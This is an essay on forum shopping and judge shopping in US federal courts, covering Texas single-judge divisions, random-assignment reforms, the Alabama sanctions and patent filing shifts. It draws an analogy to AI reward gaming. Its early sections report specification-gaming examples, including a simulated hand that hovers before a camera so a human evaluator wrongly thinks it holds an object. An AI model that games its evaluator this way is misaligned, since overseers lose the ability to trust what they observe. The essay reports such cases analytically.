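# Forum shopping and litigation strategy as ways of gaming judges who adapt

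## Fixed rules, judges who adapt, and the question of whether gaming only moves

Forum shopping is the practice of choosing, among the courts open to a party, the one most likely to favour it. In the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, a lawyer who opens a civil suit online selects one of the court's divisions, each named after a town, from a pull-down menu (*Attorney Guide for Opening a Civil Case/Filing a Complaint*, 2022). Under the court's *General Order Assigning Civil and Criminal Actions* (2026), in force since April 2026, Judge Rodney Gilstrap receives 90 percent of the civil cases that start in Marshall and one other judge takes the rest, so a plaintiff who selects Marshall will very probably get Gilstrap.

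This matters because judges are a common answer to a weakness of fixed rules. A tax code or safety standard covers only what its drafters foresaw, so people who study the text can often comply with every word and still defeat its purpose. A judge decides after the conduct, when she can see what was done, and can change how she reads the rule in response. A regulator with enough discretion can do the same. Both are adaptive adjudicators. Gaming an adjudicator means raising one's chance of a favourable decision without improving the merits of one's conduct or case. But the plaintiff in Marshall can still do this by choosing a judge instead of looking for a gap in patent law. The question of whether adaptive adjudicators reduce gaming or only redirect it has come up again in machine learning, where developers train AI systems against evaluators that they also retrain.

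### Courts, venue and precedent

Federal lawsuits in the United States begin in a district court, where witnesses testify and a judge or jury decides who is liable. The loser may go to a court of appeals. Appellate judges check whether the proceedings were fair and whether the trial court applied the law correctly, but they do not retry the case or hear new evidence, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public information service. The 94 districts are grouped into 12 regional circuits, each with its own court of appeals, and a separate Federal Circuit hears patent appeals from the whole country. The Supreme Court hears argument in fewer than 100 cases a year, according to U.S. Courts, so most appellate rulings are final.

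A precedent is a past decision that binds or guides later ones. A court of appeals' rulings bind the lower courts in its circuit, while a district judge's rulings bind no other judge. In *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?* (2024), the legal scholars Gugliuzza and Anderson describe a district judgeship as less prestigious and less influential than an appellate seat, but they think a district judge has much more power within a single case. She sits alone, many of her daily decisions are discretionary, and many others never reach an appeal because the parties settle first.

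Venue rules determine which districts a plaintiff may sue in. The patent statute, for instance, allows a suit where the defendant resides, or where it has infringed the patent and has a regular and established place of business. This gives plaintiffs a good deal of choice when they sue a company with offices in many states. More than half of the districts are split into geographic divisions. Most districts choose the judge at random, but some draw only from the judges of the division where the plaintiff filed. U.S. Courts acknowledges that a plaintiff who files in a single-judge division of such a district knows which judge will get the case. Gugliuzza and Anderson cite a count of 81 divisions, spread over 30 districts, in which one or two judges hear all cases. Many courts limit the problem by requiring some factual link between the case and the division, but the Texas districts that patent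 owners favour do not.

Most civil cases end in a settlement, an agreement that usually doesn't declare anyone right or wrong, according to the American Bar Association's *Steps in a Trial*. Only 1.0 percent of the civil cases that federal district courts closed in 2016 had reached trial, down from 4.3 percent in 1990, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. The rest include cases that a judge dismissed or decided from written filings. Even a plaintiff who never expects a jury trial can therefore have reason to choose a particular court. According to Gugliuzza and Anderson, patent plaintiffs mostly look for procedure that strengthens their position in settlement talks.

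### Specification gaming and reward models

AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for meeting the letter of an objective but missing its point. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected about 60 examples, many of them from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over. In another, a boat in a racing game earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled through the same blocks instead of finishing the race. In both cases the algorithm worked properly, but the designers had specified the wrong objective.

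One response is to stop writing the objective by hand. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences from those judgments. It then scores the outputs of the model being trained, called the policy. Policies game reward models too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that had to grasp an object while a human evaluator watched through a camera. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding it. Further feedback can correct such an exploit, so a reward model that its developers keep retraining is roughly comparable to a judge who adapts. Heavy training against a fixed reward model invites overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

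### Why a judge looks like the remedy

Anyone who looked at the upturned Lego block would see that it wasn't stacked on anything. Much of the case for deciding after the fact is that a judge only has to recognise a trick, whereas whoever writes a rule has to imagine it in advance. Krakovna and colleagues likewise justify learning a reward from people on the grounds that it is often easier to tell whether an outcome has been achieved than to specify it.

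Tax law offers a well-known example. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares held by a company she owned without paying the tax due on a dividend. Relying on a provision for corporate reorganizations, she set up a second company, had the first transfer the shares to it, dissolved the new company six days after creating it, and took the shares herself. Her steps fitted the words of the statute. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the Supreme Court upheld the tax anyway, because a reorganization under the statute had to serve some business purpose and hers served none. The ruling also set a precedent that made the same scheme harder for later taxpayers to use.

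However, the freedom to read a rule by its purpose, which lets a judge stop Gregory's manoeuvre, can also give litigants a reason to choose that judge. Klerman and Reilly (2016) examined courts that try to attract lawsuits in *Forum Selling*, and suggest that open-ended standards may be less desirable than precise rules because they give a motivated judge more leeway to tilt the law towards plaintiffs. Appeals do little to correct a procedural tilt, because appellate courts defer to the trial judge on most procedural questions and disregard errors they consider harmless. They also generally wait for a final judgment, which may never come if the case settles.

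### The relocation claim

The relocation claim holds that an adaptive evaluator only moves gaming from the rule to the evaluator, without reducing it. In its strong form, the total amount of gaming is unchanged because when a judge closes a loophole, parties game the judge instead and regain all the advantage they lost. In its weak form, some of the gaming moves to the evaluator and the rest may well disappear.

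The weak form is easy to establish, since one plaintiff who gives up on a loophole and files in Marshall for the sake of the judge would be enough. It therefore tells us little until someone estimates how much gaming moves. The strong form, that the total amount of gaming stays the same, is much more ambitious, and it is hard to see why it should hold. If influencing the choice of judge costs more than exploiting the old loophole did, or gives a smaller advantage, some parties will stop trying and the total will fall. For the total to stay the same, parties would always need a substitute of about equal value at about the same cost. The total could also rise, since a judge with discretion may offer openings that a rigid rule never had.

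According to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026), an attempt to spread out patent filings in one Texas division sent plaintiffs to another part of the state. Gaming moved from one judge to another, which is different from moving from a rule to a judge. A count of filings also does not show whether the plaintiffs did as well in the new court as in the old.

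Parties can influence an adaptive adjudicator in four ways: through who decides, what the decider is shown, which disputes reach a decision, and what the decider gains from being chosen. The pull-down menu in Texas lets parties influence who decides. Regulatory arbitrage does the same for a firm, which changes where or in what form it does something, but not the economic substance, so that a lighter rule or regulator applies.

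Lawyers largely determine what a judge or jury sees, because they frame the claim and select the evidence. Courts of appeals take no new evidence, so the selection made at trial also shapes any later appeal. The simulated hand in front of the camera similarly influenced its evaluator by controlling what the evaluator saw.

Settlement lets parties influence which disputes judges decide. This matters most to repeat players, who litigate the same kind of issue many times and so care about future rules as well as the present case. They can pay to settle the cases they expect to lose and keep litigating those likely to set a useful precedent. Judges then adapt, in good faith, to a sample of disputes that one side has selected.

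A judge's personal gain is the least obvious thing for litigants to exploit, since federal district judges have life tenure and a fixed salary. But Gugliuzza and Anderson find reasons why some judges seek more work, including intellectual interest, prestige, business for the local bar and a career after the bench. A judge with such motives has to offer something to the parties who choose where to file, and shaping procedure or rulings to attract them is called forum selling.

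### A test for gaming

An unexpected win does not prove gaming. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block with Move 37, which surprised human experts when the program AlphaGo played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and they concede that no objective method separates the two kinds of solution. For courts, a workable test is whether the same case would fare as well before another competent decision-maker. If it would, the party owes its success to the merits. If it would fare worse, the difference shows how much the party gained from the choice of decision-maker.

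Comparing win rates is not enough to apply the test. Gugliuzza and Anderson cite a study of suits from 2008 and 2009 in which patent owners won 45 percent of the time in the Eastern District of Texas and 26 percent overall. The gap is suggestive, but plaintiffs choose which cases to bring to Texas, so the two figures describe different sets of cases. Random assignment comes closer to what the test requires because it sends similar cases to different judges.

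The word "competent" also matters, because a party with a difficult technical case may do better before a judge who understands the technology simply because a novice would get the answer wrong. Choosing a judge for that expertise is not gaming. Klerman and Reilly make a related exception for sophisticated companies that agree on a court in their contract, since the problem arises when the plaintiff chooses alone. Neither company knows who will end up suing, and both want the deal to be worth as much as possible, so they have reason to prefer an unbiased and efficient court.

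Lawyers often regard gaming in this sense as part of the job, and it need not be misconduct. Gugliuzza and Anderson quote the legal scholar Friedrich Juenger, who wrote in 1989 that failure to select an advantageous forum "may amount to malpractice", since attorneys owe it to their clients to sue wherever they can expect the best result. The Texas attorney general's office openly told Judge Drew Tipton that it had sued the federal government in the town of Victoria "because of our experience with you", Law&Crime reported. The profession is less comfortable when litigants choose a particular judge rather than just a court. The American Bar Association (2023) objected to filing rules that let litigants pick their judge, and its main example was Waco, Texas, where patent owners had brought nearly a quarter of the country's patent cases before one judge.

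## Choosing the court or the judge: what the choice is worth and what random assignment does to it

A plaintiff who wants a favourable court can choose only among those the law allows. Rules of jurisdiction determine whether a case can go to a state court, a federal court or either, and which courts have power over the defendant. Venue rules then narrow the federal choices to certain districts. The choice is narrow when one accident injures one person close to home, but wide for plaintiffs who sue the federal government. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for random assignment, says in *Judge Shopping, Explained* (2025) that these plaintiffs can generally use any district where they can show a local connection. Until Congress lifted the requirement in 1988, they also needed a connection to the particular division of the district.

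Plaintiffs can sometimes create the connection themselves. The Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, an anti-abortion organisation based in Tennessee, incorporated in Amarillo, Texas, and sued there over the abortion pill mifepristone just after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Amarillo has one federal judge, Matthew Kacsmaryk, whom the Brennan Center describes as a self-proclaimed abortion opponent. In 2023 he ruled against the drug with nationwide effect. The Supreme Court paused his decision and eventually dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake required to sue.

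Lawyers next estimate how each court on the list would treat their case. They seldom describe this in public, but a disciplinary inquiry in Alabama put one team's reasoning on the record, and Judge Liles Burke set it out in *Boe v. Marshall* (M.D. Ala. 2025). The lawyers were preparing to challenge a state ban on puberty blockers and hormone therapy for transgender minors. One of them testified that they had considered which judges sat in each district and how those judges would respond to their claims. They chose the Northern District, partly because most of their clients lived there and partly because some of the team knew its judges better. They sued within hours of the governor signing the ban because a second group was preparing its own challenge, and they expected whoever filed first to control the litigation if a court combined the two cases.

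Defendants can respond by removing many cases from state to federal court, without anyone's permission. Removal changes the judge and the procedure, but, as *The Mall of Litigation* (2021) explains, the federal court must still apply the state's substantive law in a suit between citizens of different states. To move a case from one federal district to another, defendants must persuade the judge that a transfer would serve the convenience of the parties and witnesses and the interest of justice. They can also argue that the court has no power over them, that the venue is improper, or that a court elsewhere would be far more convenient. A company that expects a lawsuit can sue first, in a court it prefers, and ask for a declaration that it has done nothing wrong. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) describes all this maneuvering as an accepted litigation strategy that every litigant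 uses.

A motion to transfer has a weakness because the judge whom the plaintiff chose decides it. In 1996 an insurer asked to move a case from Galveston, Texas, to Houston because Galveston had no commercial airport. Judge Kent refused, and assured the company that the road between the two cities was paved and lighted. The refusal probably inconvenienced the company little, since its staff could fly to Houston and drive less than forty miles to the Galveston courthouse. Letting the chosen judge decide the motion is more troubling when the plaintiff picked him for his views, and the Brennan Center notes that a ruling on venue is difficult to appeal.

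### The gain from picking the best of several forums

Suppose that a case would have a different chance of success in each forum, and that these chances follow a bell curve around their average with standard deviation s. A plaintiff who lands in a forum at random can expect the average. A plaintiff who knows the chances and picks the best of n forums can expect the average plus s times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a case that would win 40 percent of the time on average, this gives:

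| Forums to choose from | Expected maximum | Chance of winning if s is 5 points | Chance of winning if s is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 42.8% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 52.5% | 65.1% |

With s at 5 points, a choice of ten forums raises a plaintiff's chance of winning from 40 percent to about 48 percent on the same merits. On a $10 million claim, that increase is worth about $770,000, and the plaintiff can collect much of it without a trial because the defendant will pay more to settle. Most of the gain comes from the first few forums. If Congress cut a plaintiff's list from a hundred forums to ten, about 60 percent of the advantage would remain.

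Real plaintiffs do not know the chances exactly. If their estimates have a correlation of r with the true chances, the expected gain shrinks to r times the figure above, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. This helps explain the appeal of choosing an individual judge. Lawyers can improve their estimates by reading her past rulings, and a single judge can differ from the average much more than a whole court, whose members partly offset one another.

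Random assignment within a pool of judges reduces the expected gain from choosing among them to zero, but the plaintiff may still be able to choose the pool. If a hundred judges sit in ten districts of ten, and their leanings are unrelated to where they sit, the district averages have a standard deviation of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. Choosing the best district then gains about 2.4 points, compared with 12.5 for choosing the best judge. But judges with similar views probably cluster. If half of the variance lay between districts, choosing the best one would gain about 5.7 points, and only a random draw from all hundred judges would bring the gain to zero.

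The draw also has to be final. Suppose a plaintiff can drop the case once after learning the judge's name and file again for a new draw. Half the time she draws an above-average judge, worth 0.8 s on average, and keeps that judge. The other half of the time she files again, and the second draw is worth nothing on average. The option is therefore worth 0.4 s, or 2 points.

### Win rates after transfer and removal

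The size of s is hard to establish in real courts, because nobody tries the same case in several of them. The legal scholars Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg examined three million federal civil cases and found that plaintiffs won 58 percent of the judgments in cases that stayed in their original court, but only 29 percent in cases that a judge had transferred. In *Simplifying the Choice of Forum* (1997), they defended these results against a critic and added figures for removal.

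The raw gap overstates the effect, as they had warned from the start. About 32 percent of the judgments in untransferred cases were default judgments, which a court usually enters because the defendant never responded. The share was about 4 percent in transferred cases, since a defendant who has just fought for a new court is unlikely to ignore the suit. Steinberg (1997) pointed out in a critique, *Simplifying the Choice of Forum*, that this 28-point difference nearly matches the 29-point difference in win rates.

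The two differences don't cancel out, because taking out the defaults also reduces the number of judgments. Of every 100 judgments in untransferred cases, 26 wins remain among 68, or 38 percent. In transferred cases, 25 wins remain among 96, or 26 percent. In the actual data, the win rates without defaults were 41 and 27 percent. Clermont and Eisenberg then used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding other recorded factors constant. A transfer by itself lowered a plaintiff's chance of winning from 50 percent to 40 percent. In cases between citizens of different states, removal lowered it from 50 percent to 39 percent. The same state's law governs such a case before and after removal, so a change of law cannot account for the drop.

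A harder objection to answer is that transferred cases may be weaker. Regression cannot adjust for this because court records do not include the strength of a claim. If plaintiffs with weak cases are more inclined to try an improbable forum, and judges then transfer those cases, some of the drop would have occurred without any transfer. Another bias works in the opposite direction. Among transferred cases, 64 percent ended in a dismissal without a judgment, mostly because plaintiffs dropped or neglected them, compared with 53 percent of the others. Plaintiffs seem to give up more often once they lose their forum, and a study of judgments does not count those defeats. Ten points is therefore a reasonable but uncertain estimate of the effect.

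If plaintiffs typically chose among ten forums, a loss of ten points would imply an s of about 6.5 points. The typical s is probably smaller, because transferred cases are those in which the defendant cared enough to fight over the forum and a judge agreed that it mattered. Clermont and Eisenberg counted transfer motions in fewer than 5 percent of cases and believe that most plaintiffs choose a basically fair court.

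Steinberg also doubted that the second court gets more cases right. The defendant asked for that court, so plaintiffs' lower win rate there might only mean that the advantage has moved from the plaintiff to the defendant. Clermont and Eisenberg replied that a defendant has to convince a judge that the other forum is much better. That is a good answer for transfers, but not for removal, which the defendant can trigger alone. The drop after removal could just as well come from federal courts that favour defendants. Steinberg, Clermont and Eisenberg still all supported narrowing the plaintiff's initial choice if forum does affect outcomes.

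### Single-judge divisions and suits against the government

Judges probably differ by much more than 5 points when a lawsuit concerns a disputed government policy. In *Are Trump Judges Different*, Klerman (2026) examined challenges to the second Trump administration's immigration policies. Trump's nominees to the lower courts were twice as likely to vote for the government as other Republican presidents' nominees. He found no statistically significant difference between those other Republican nominees and Democratic ones. Judges aged 55 or younger account for almost all of the gap, and Klerman suggests that the prospect of promotion may influence them. Because Trump's nominees voted for the government at twice the rate of the other Republican nominees, the gap is as large as the latter's entire rate, which is far more than 5 points unless they hardly ever sided with the government.

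Texas made heavy use of such differences during the Biden administration. When its lawyers told Judge Tipton about their experience with him, they were explaining why they had sued in Victoria rather than in Houston, another large city or the border. The Justice Department asked for a transfer, and the court refused. According to Law&Crime's *The federal judiciary is trying to put a stop to 'judge shopping'*, the department counted 28 suits that Texas had filed against the federal government in federal courts there. All 28 were in seven divisions whose rules left few possible judges, and 18 were in divisions with just one.

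Casady (2022) reported an earlier count by the law professor Stephen Vladeck that included suits filed outside the state. Texas had filed 20 of 28 suits in its own federal courts, and 19 of those 20 went to Republican-appointed judges. That proportion depends partly on who the federal judges in Texas are. The choice of divisions is stronger evidence of judge shopping, and the statement in Tipton's courtroom is stronger still.

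Liberal plaintiffs also look for friendly courts, but mostly larger ones. CBS News' *The courts where nationwide injunctions are originating* reports that, among suits seeking nationwide relief, Victoria was the most common venue for challenges to the Biden administration and Amarillo the third most common. Opponents of the first Trump administration mainly used larger courts in the western states. Early in Trump's second term, 34 of the more than 300 suits CBS was tracking were in Massachusetts, whose appeals court CBS described as the country's bluest.

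In expected gain, picking a pool of judges differs from picking the judge only in degree, although possibly by a large one. Mead, in *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law*, regards the two as categorically different. A plaintiff who files in Massachusetts improves her odds but may still draw a judge who rejects her claim. The Brennan Center argues that this uncertainty also gives lawyers reason to make more moderate arguments, since they don't know which judge they will get. A plaintiff in a single-judge division can tailor her arguments to that judge, and may even pick one who has already ruled for someone else on nearly the same claim.

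### The Judicial Conference's policy of March 2024

Most federal courts already treated random assignment as the norm. Mead gives two reasons for it that apply to any lawsuit: a party who picks the judge gains an unfair advantage, and the public stops believing that the court is neutral. For suits that could strike down a regulation or statute, he adds that everyone subject to the law has an interest in an average ruling rather than an outlier's. Random assignment keeps a party from choosing its judge, but judges still disagree, so some litigants will still be unlucky in the judge they draw.

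In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, tried to extend random assignment to single-judge divisions. U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) announced that courts would choose a judge at random from the whole district whenever a civil suit sought to block or compel state or federal action. The committee behind the policy reasoned that hearing a case locally matters less when the ruling may affect an entire state or the country.

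The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024) followed three days later and was weaker. Under it, district courts "should apply" district-wide assignment to suits over the statewide or nationwide enforcement of a law. A federal statute lets each court divide its own work, and officials confirmed that they could not force courts to comply, as ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* reported. By then Senator Mitch McConnell had written to about a dozen chief judges, advising them to ignore the change. Senator Thom Tillis also signed the letter, although in 2021 he had complained that patent cases were concentrated before one judge in Waco. The court there began spreading such cases over twelve judges in 2022.

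Some judges had practical objections. Alia Moses, chief judge of the Western District of Texas, said that her district covers 93,000 square miles and that the next courthouse can be a multiday drive away. The chair of the conference's executive committee suggested holding some proceedings online. Some other districts with many divisions already draw from all their judges wherever the plaintiff files. Shanor (2023) gives northern New York and western Missouri as examples in *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule to Increase the Randomness*, her request with the Brennan Center for a binding rule. Neither is as large as Moses's district, but the remaining difficulty is travel, and it affects only the small share of cases that the policy covers.

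The committee foresaw that a plaintiff might game the new policy by filing a modest local complaint, getting the local judge, and then amending the complaint to ask for a nationwide order. The guidance therefore suggests that the judge return the case for a new draw if the plaintiff makes that request within 30 days or before the case has made significant progress. A plaintiff might still wait longer, but few who want to stop a policy quickly could wait that long.

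Many districts complied. By February 2025 courts in Florida, Indiana, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Virginia had changed their rules, according to the Brennan Center, and others already had safeguards. Obama and Biden appointed the judges in Massachusetts's two single-judge divisions, so liberal plaintiffs stood to lose from the order there. Vladeck told CBS that the only real holdout was the Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo. Its chief judge had told Congress that his colleagues' consensus was to make no change, as Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024) note in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter*.

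Counting the districts that adopted random assignment makes the policy look more successful than it was. A plaintiff who shops for a forum files in the most favourable one, so changes to the others do not affect her while that one stays open. A conservative group that can establish a connection to Amarillo loses little when a district in Indiana starts assigning judges at random.

Congress could close the gap with a statute, and members of both parties have introduced bills. One of them, the Fair Courts Act of 2023, would have limited any judge's chance of getting a given case to 25 percent. If each division had four equally likely judges with independent leanings, the average leaning would vary half as much between divisions as it would with one judge each, so a plaintiff would gain half as much by choosing among them. In July 2026 a Senate Republican introduced another bill, but court observers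 doubted that it would make much difference, according to Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect*.

### The Alabama lawyers who tried to escape a judge

Lawyers sometimes try to avoid the random assignment of judges. The second group that challenged Alabama's ban wanted Judge Myron Thompson, who was hearing another of its cases. It filed in his district and marked the new suit as related to an earlier one. Courts commonly send related cases to the same judge for efficiency, so marking a suit as related can bypass random assignment.

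The plan failed on April 15, 2022, when both teams' cases went to Judge Burke. Within two hours, both teams had dropped their cases under a rule that lets plaintiffs withdraw a new suit without the judge's consent. One team abandoned the litigation. The other recruited new plaintiffs and filed in the neighbouring district, hoping for a different judge, but that case also went to Burke. He then granted the emergency injunction they wanted, even though the lawyers had rated their chances before him as "slim to none".

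A panel of three judges found that eleven lawyers had committed misconduct by judge shopping. In February 2025 Burke sanctioned three people. He publicly reprimanded Melody Eagan and Jeffrey Doss for trying to manipulate the random assignment, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. He also reprimanded Carl Charles and ordered him to pay $5,000, but for misleading the panel about a telephone call to Thompson's chambers. Prosecutors later charged Charles with making a false statement, but a court dismissed the indictment in a sealed order, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge-Shopping Indictment in Alabama Dropped in Sealed Order* (2026) reported.

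The lawyers appealed. Arnold's *Law Profs Urge 11th Circ. To Toss Judge-Shopping Sanctions* (2025) reports that seven law professors supported them, arguing that federal law does not forbid judge shopping and that the sanctions could discourage lawyers from taking unpaid cases. Law360's *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al* records that in January 2026 Eagan and Doss told the court of appeals that their accusers were trying to rewrite the rules of civil procedure. They have a point, because the rule they used contains no exception for plaintiffs who dislike their judge. But a plaintiff who may withdraw and refile after every unfavourable draw effectively chooses the judge, though it takes longer.

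These sanctions are hard to reconcile with the treatment of Texas. Both sets of lawyers tried to influence which judge would decide their case, and Texas did so repeatedly and with more success. The legal difference is that the local rules in Texas openly let litigants choose a judge, while the Alabama lawyers tried to get around a procedure meant to prevent that choice. Disciplining lawyers can therefore protect random assignment where it exists, but it doesn't stop litigants from choosing a judge by filing in a division that has only one.

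### *Trump v. CASA* and the position in 2026

A plaintiff's expected reward is the chance of winning multiplied by the value of a win. Random assignment reduces the chance of winning, and the Supreme Court reduced the value of a win in *Trump v. CASA* (2025). Several district judges had blocked President Trump's order to end birthright citizenship for some children born in the United States. They did so with universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. The Court held that such injunctions probably exceed the power that Congress gave the federal courts, and that a judge may go only as far as necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

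This should have made a friendly judge less valuable, since one ruling in Amarillo or Boston could no longer automatically suspend a policy nationwide. But the Court did not rule out class actions, in which a few plaintiffs represent many others, and it left open whether judges can still set aside a regulation for everyone under the statute that governs federal agencies. So a plaintiff can ask a friendly judge for a different kind of order with a similar reach. Even a temporary order may help a plaintiff because, as the Brennan Center points out, plaintiffs who eventually lose in the Supreme Court can still delay a national policy for months.

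Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026) summarizes Daniel and Alex Klerman's study of challenges to immigration policy under Biden and Trump. Liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shopped for forums, but only conservatives shopped for individual judges. On the limited evidence so far, the Klermans judge both *CASA* and the 2024 policy ineffective at curbing either practice. They recommend random assignment across the whole country for litigation of national importance, the only version that would leave plaintiffs no pool of judges to choose. Mead notes that Congress already uses something similar. When several parties challenge the same regulation in different courts of appeals, a random draw selects the circuit.

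The finding that only conservatives judge shop may reflect opportunity more than scruples. Single-judge divisions are more common in rural and conservative areas, according to the Brennan Center, and the Alabama case involved lawyers from civil rights groups. Liberal plaintiffs would probably judge shop too if more of these divisions were in liberal areas.

The federal government has since begun to use the same courts as a plaintiff. In September 2026, KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* reported that the Justice Department was increasingly filing in the Northern District of Texas, which still assigns cases by division. The New York Times reporter Mattathias Schwartz told the station that the administration complains about "rogue" judges when it loses elsewhere, but not when a single judge in North Texas rules its way. In October,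 Law360's *FTC Gender Care Suit Sparks Latest Judge-Shopping Debate* described similar concerns about the Federal Trade Commission's suit against a transgender health organisation in a Texas district. The Judicial Conference's policy might not cover such a case even if every court adopted it, because the policy applies to suits that seek to block or compel the enforcement of a law across a state or the country, and this one is an agency's action against a single organisation.

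### The defence of forum shopping

Juan Proaño, chief executive of the League of United Latin American Citizens, which challenged the birthright citizenship order in New Hampshire, defended forum shopping to CBS. Like Juenger, he regards finding the best venue as part of an advocate's job. The argument is strongest when the alternative court would give the client no real hearing. A judge with a crowded docket or a hostile view of a whole class of claims can deny people a remedy the law entitles them to, and the ability to sue elsewhere protects them. On this view, a low win rate in some courts might reflect a bias towards defendants, in which case a plaintiff who avoids those courts is correcting an error. Clermont and Eisenberg's figures cannot rule this out, because they show that outcomes change with the forum but not which outcome is correct.

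Fixing the venue by rule may also give the choice of court to the defendant. In a dispute over deportations under the Alien Enemies Act, the Supreme Court required detainees to sue in the district where the government held them. Mead's *Executive Branch Forum Shopping* recounts how the government then moved detainees out of districts whose judges were issuing protective orders and into districts that had declined to act. The rule had taken the choice of court from the detainees and given it to the government, which controlled where they were held. Similarly, a rule that a company can be sued only where it is headquartered would let companies choose their judges when they decide where to locate.

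Another defence of forum shopping is that courts improve when they compete for cases. Narechania, Kisch and Scoville report supporters' claims that competition widens access and gives litigants a better experience. They add that the debate tends to overlook litigants who have nowhere else to go and must share the same busy judges when forum shopping fills a court with cases. Any benefit to the plaintiffs who choose their court has to be weighed against delay or error in those other cases.

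These arguments support letting a plaintiff avoid a bad court. They give much less support to letting her name the judge, since she can escape a biased judge without being able to pick one with the opposite bias. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* treats judge shopping as too useful to litigants to disappear and proposes a different compromise, which would give both parties some ability to choose. For example, each side could strike the same number of names from a list before a random draw. Each would remove the judges who seemed worst for its case, so the expected advantage would be close to zero if both knew the judges equally well. Unlike a plain random draw, this would also keep the most extreme judges out of the case. It would work less well when one party litigates constantly and the other has never been to court, because the experienced party would know better which names to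 strike.

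## Patent suits in Texas and Delaware: where filings went after each rule change

Patent suits provide a long record of how plaintiffs respond when the rules for choosing a court change. The same federal statute applies in every district and the Federal Circuit hears the appeals, so a patent owner who prefers one district is mostly choosing a judge, a jury pool or a set of procedures. Since 1988, Congress, the Supreme Court and several district judges have widened or narrowed that choice. Each change is a rough natural experiment, although other influences on patent suits often changed around the same time.

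### The loose venue rule of 1988–1990

Until the late 1980s, patent owners could sue a company only where it resided, meaning its state of incorporation, or where it had an established place of business. In 1988 Congress amended the general venue statute so that a corporation resided in every district whose courts had power over it, and the Federal Circuit applied the new definition to patent suits in *VE Holding* (1990). The Federal Circuit also held that selling an infringing product in a state, even through a distributor, gave courts there power over the seller. Klerman and Reilly conclude that most patent plaintiffs could then sue in any district in the country.

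Forum shopping in patent cases was extensive by the late 1990s, but the Eastern District of Texas, which has no major city or technology industry, was still outside the top ten districts in 2003. It ranked first in 2007, with 13 percent of the country's patent suits. The delay suggests that a wide choice of courts was necessary for this concentration but not sufficient. Plaintiffs also needed a reason to prefer one court, and Klerman and Reilly say the district's judges provided that reason by working to attract them.

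### The 2011 ban on joining unrelated defendants

In the late 2000s many patent owners sued several unrelated companies in one case. This reduced the owners' costs and made it harder for the defendants to coordinate. It also helped keep the case in the court the owner had chosen, because one defendant with local ties could help defeat the others' requests for a transfer. Patent owners did this far more often in the Eastern District of Texas than elsewhere. In 2010 the district received 10 percent of patent suits but 25 percent of patent defendants.

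In the America Invents Act, Congress barred plaintiffs from suing unrelated companies together in one patent suit, starting September 16, 2011. On the last day before the ban, plaintiffs filed 50 suits against 800 defendants. After that, they sued companies one at a time. Patent suits nationwide nearly doubled, from 2,769 in 2010 to 5,454 in 2012, and Eastern Texas's share rose from 10 to 23 percent.

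Most of this increase comes from the way suits are counted, so it is weak evidence that the reform backfired. Because the reform required a separate suit for each defendant, the district's 23 percent of suits in 2012 is best compared with its 25 percent of defendants in 2010. By that measure, its share hardly changed. The ban made it more expensive to sue many companies at once but did little to change where plaintiffs sued them.

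The increase that followed was real, since the counting rule stayed the same. Eastern Texas's share of suits rose from 28 percent in 2014 to 44 percent in the first half of 2015, while Delaware's fell from 19 to 8 percent. No change in venue law explains this shift, so later shifts may not all be due to reforms either. Figures for single quarters are even less reliable. In the third quarter of 2015, filings in Eastern Texas fell to 435, half the record set in the previous quarter, according to Managing IP's *TXED drives 33% drop in US patent litigation in third quarter*.

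### *TC Heartland* and the fall of Eastern Texas

In *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* (2017), the Supreme Court restored the old meaning of residence for patent suits, under which an American company resides only in its state of incorporation. A patent owner can no longer sue the company in another district just because it sold a few infringing products there. The company must also have an established place of business in that district.

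Eastern Texas received over 2,500 patent suits in 2015, nearly half of the national total, but Gugliuzza and Anderson put its share after the decision at about 10 percent. Delaware, where many of the country's companies are incorporated, became the most popular district. Managing IP's *Half-year data reveals how far Eastern District of Texas has fallen* (2018) gives Delaware 19.9 percent of filings in the first half of 2018 and Eastern Texas 11.8 percent.

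Compared with early 2015, Eastern Texas had lost about 32 points, while Delaware had gained about 12 and other districts the remaining 20. Plaintiffs who strongly preferred Marshall therefore often ended up elsewhere, as a reform of this kind should ensure. But the decision left a large gap, because companies with significant operations in East Texas could still be sued there (Finnegan, *East Texas Reclaims Its Patent Crown*, 2026).

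### Waco and the order of July 2022

The Western District of Texas includes Austin, where many technology companies have offices, so patent owners could often sue them there even after *TC Heartland*. But the district had no judge whom patent owners preferred until 2018, when Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became the only district judge in its Waco division. Before his appointment, Waco received fewer than ten patent suits a year. In 2021 the Western District received nearly a thousand, almost a quarter of the national total, and practically all of them went to Albright.

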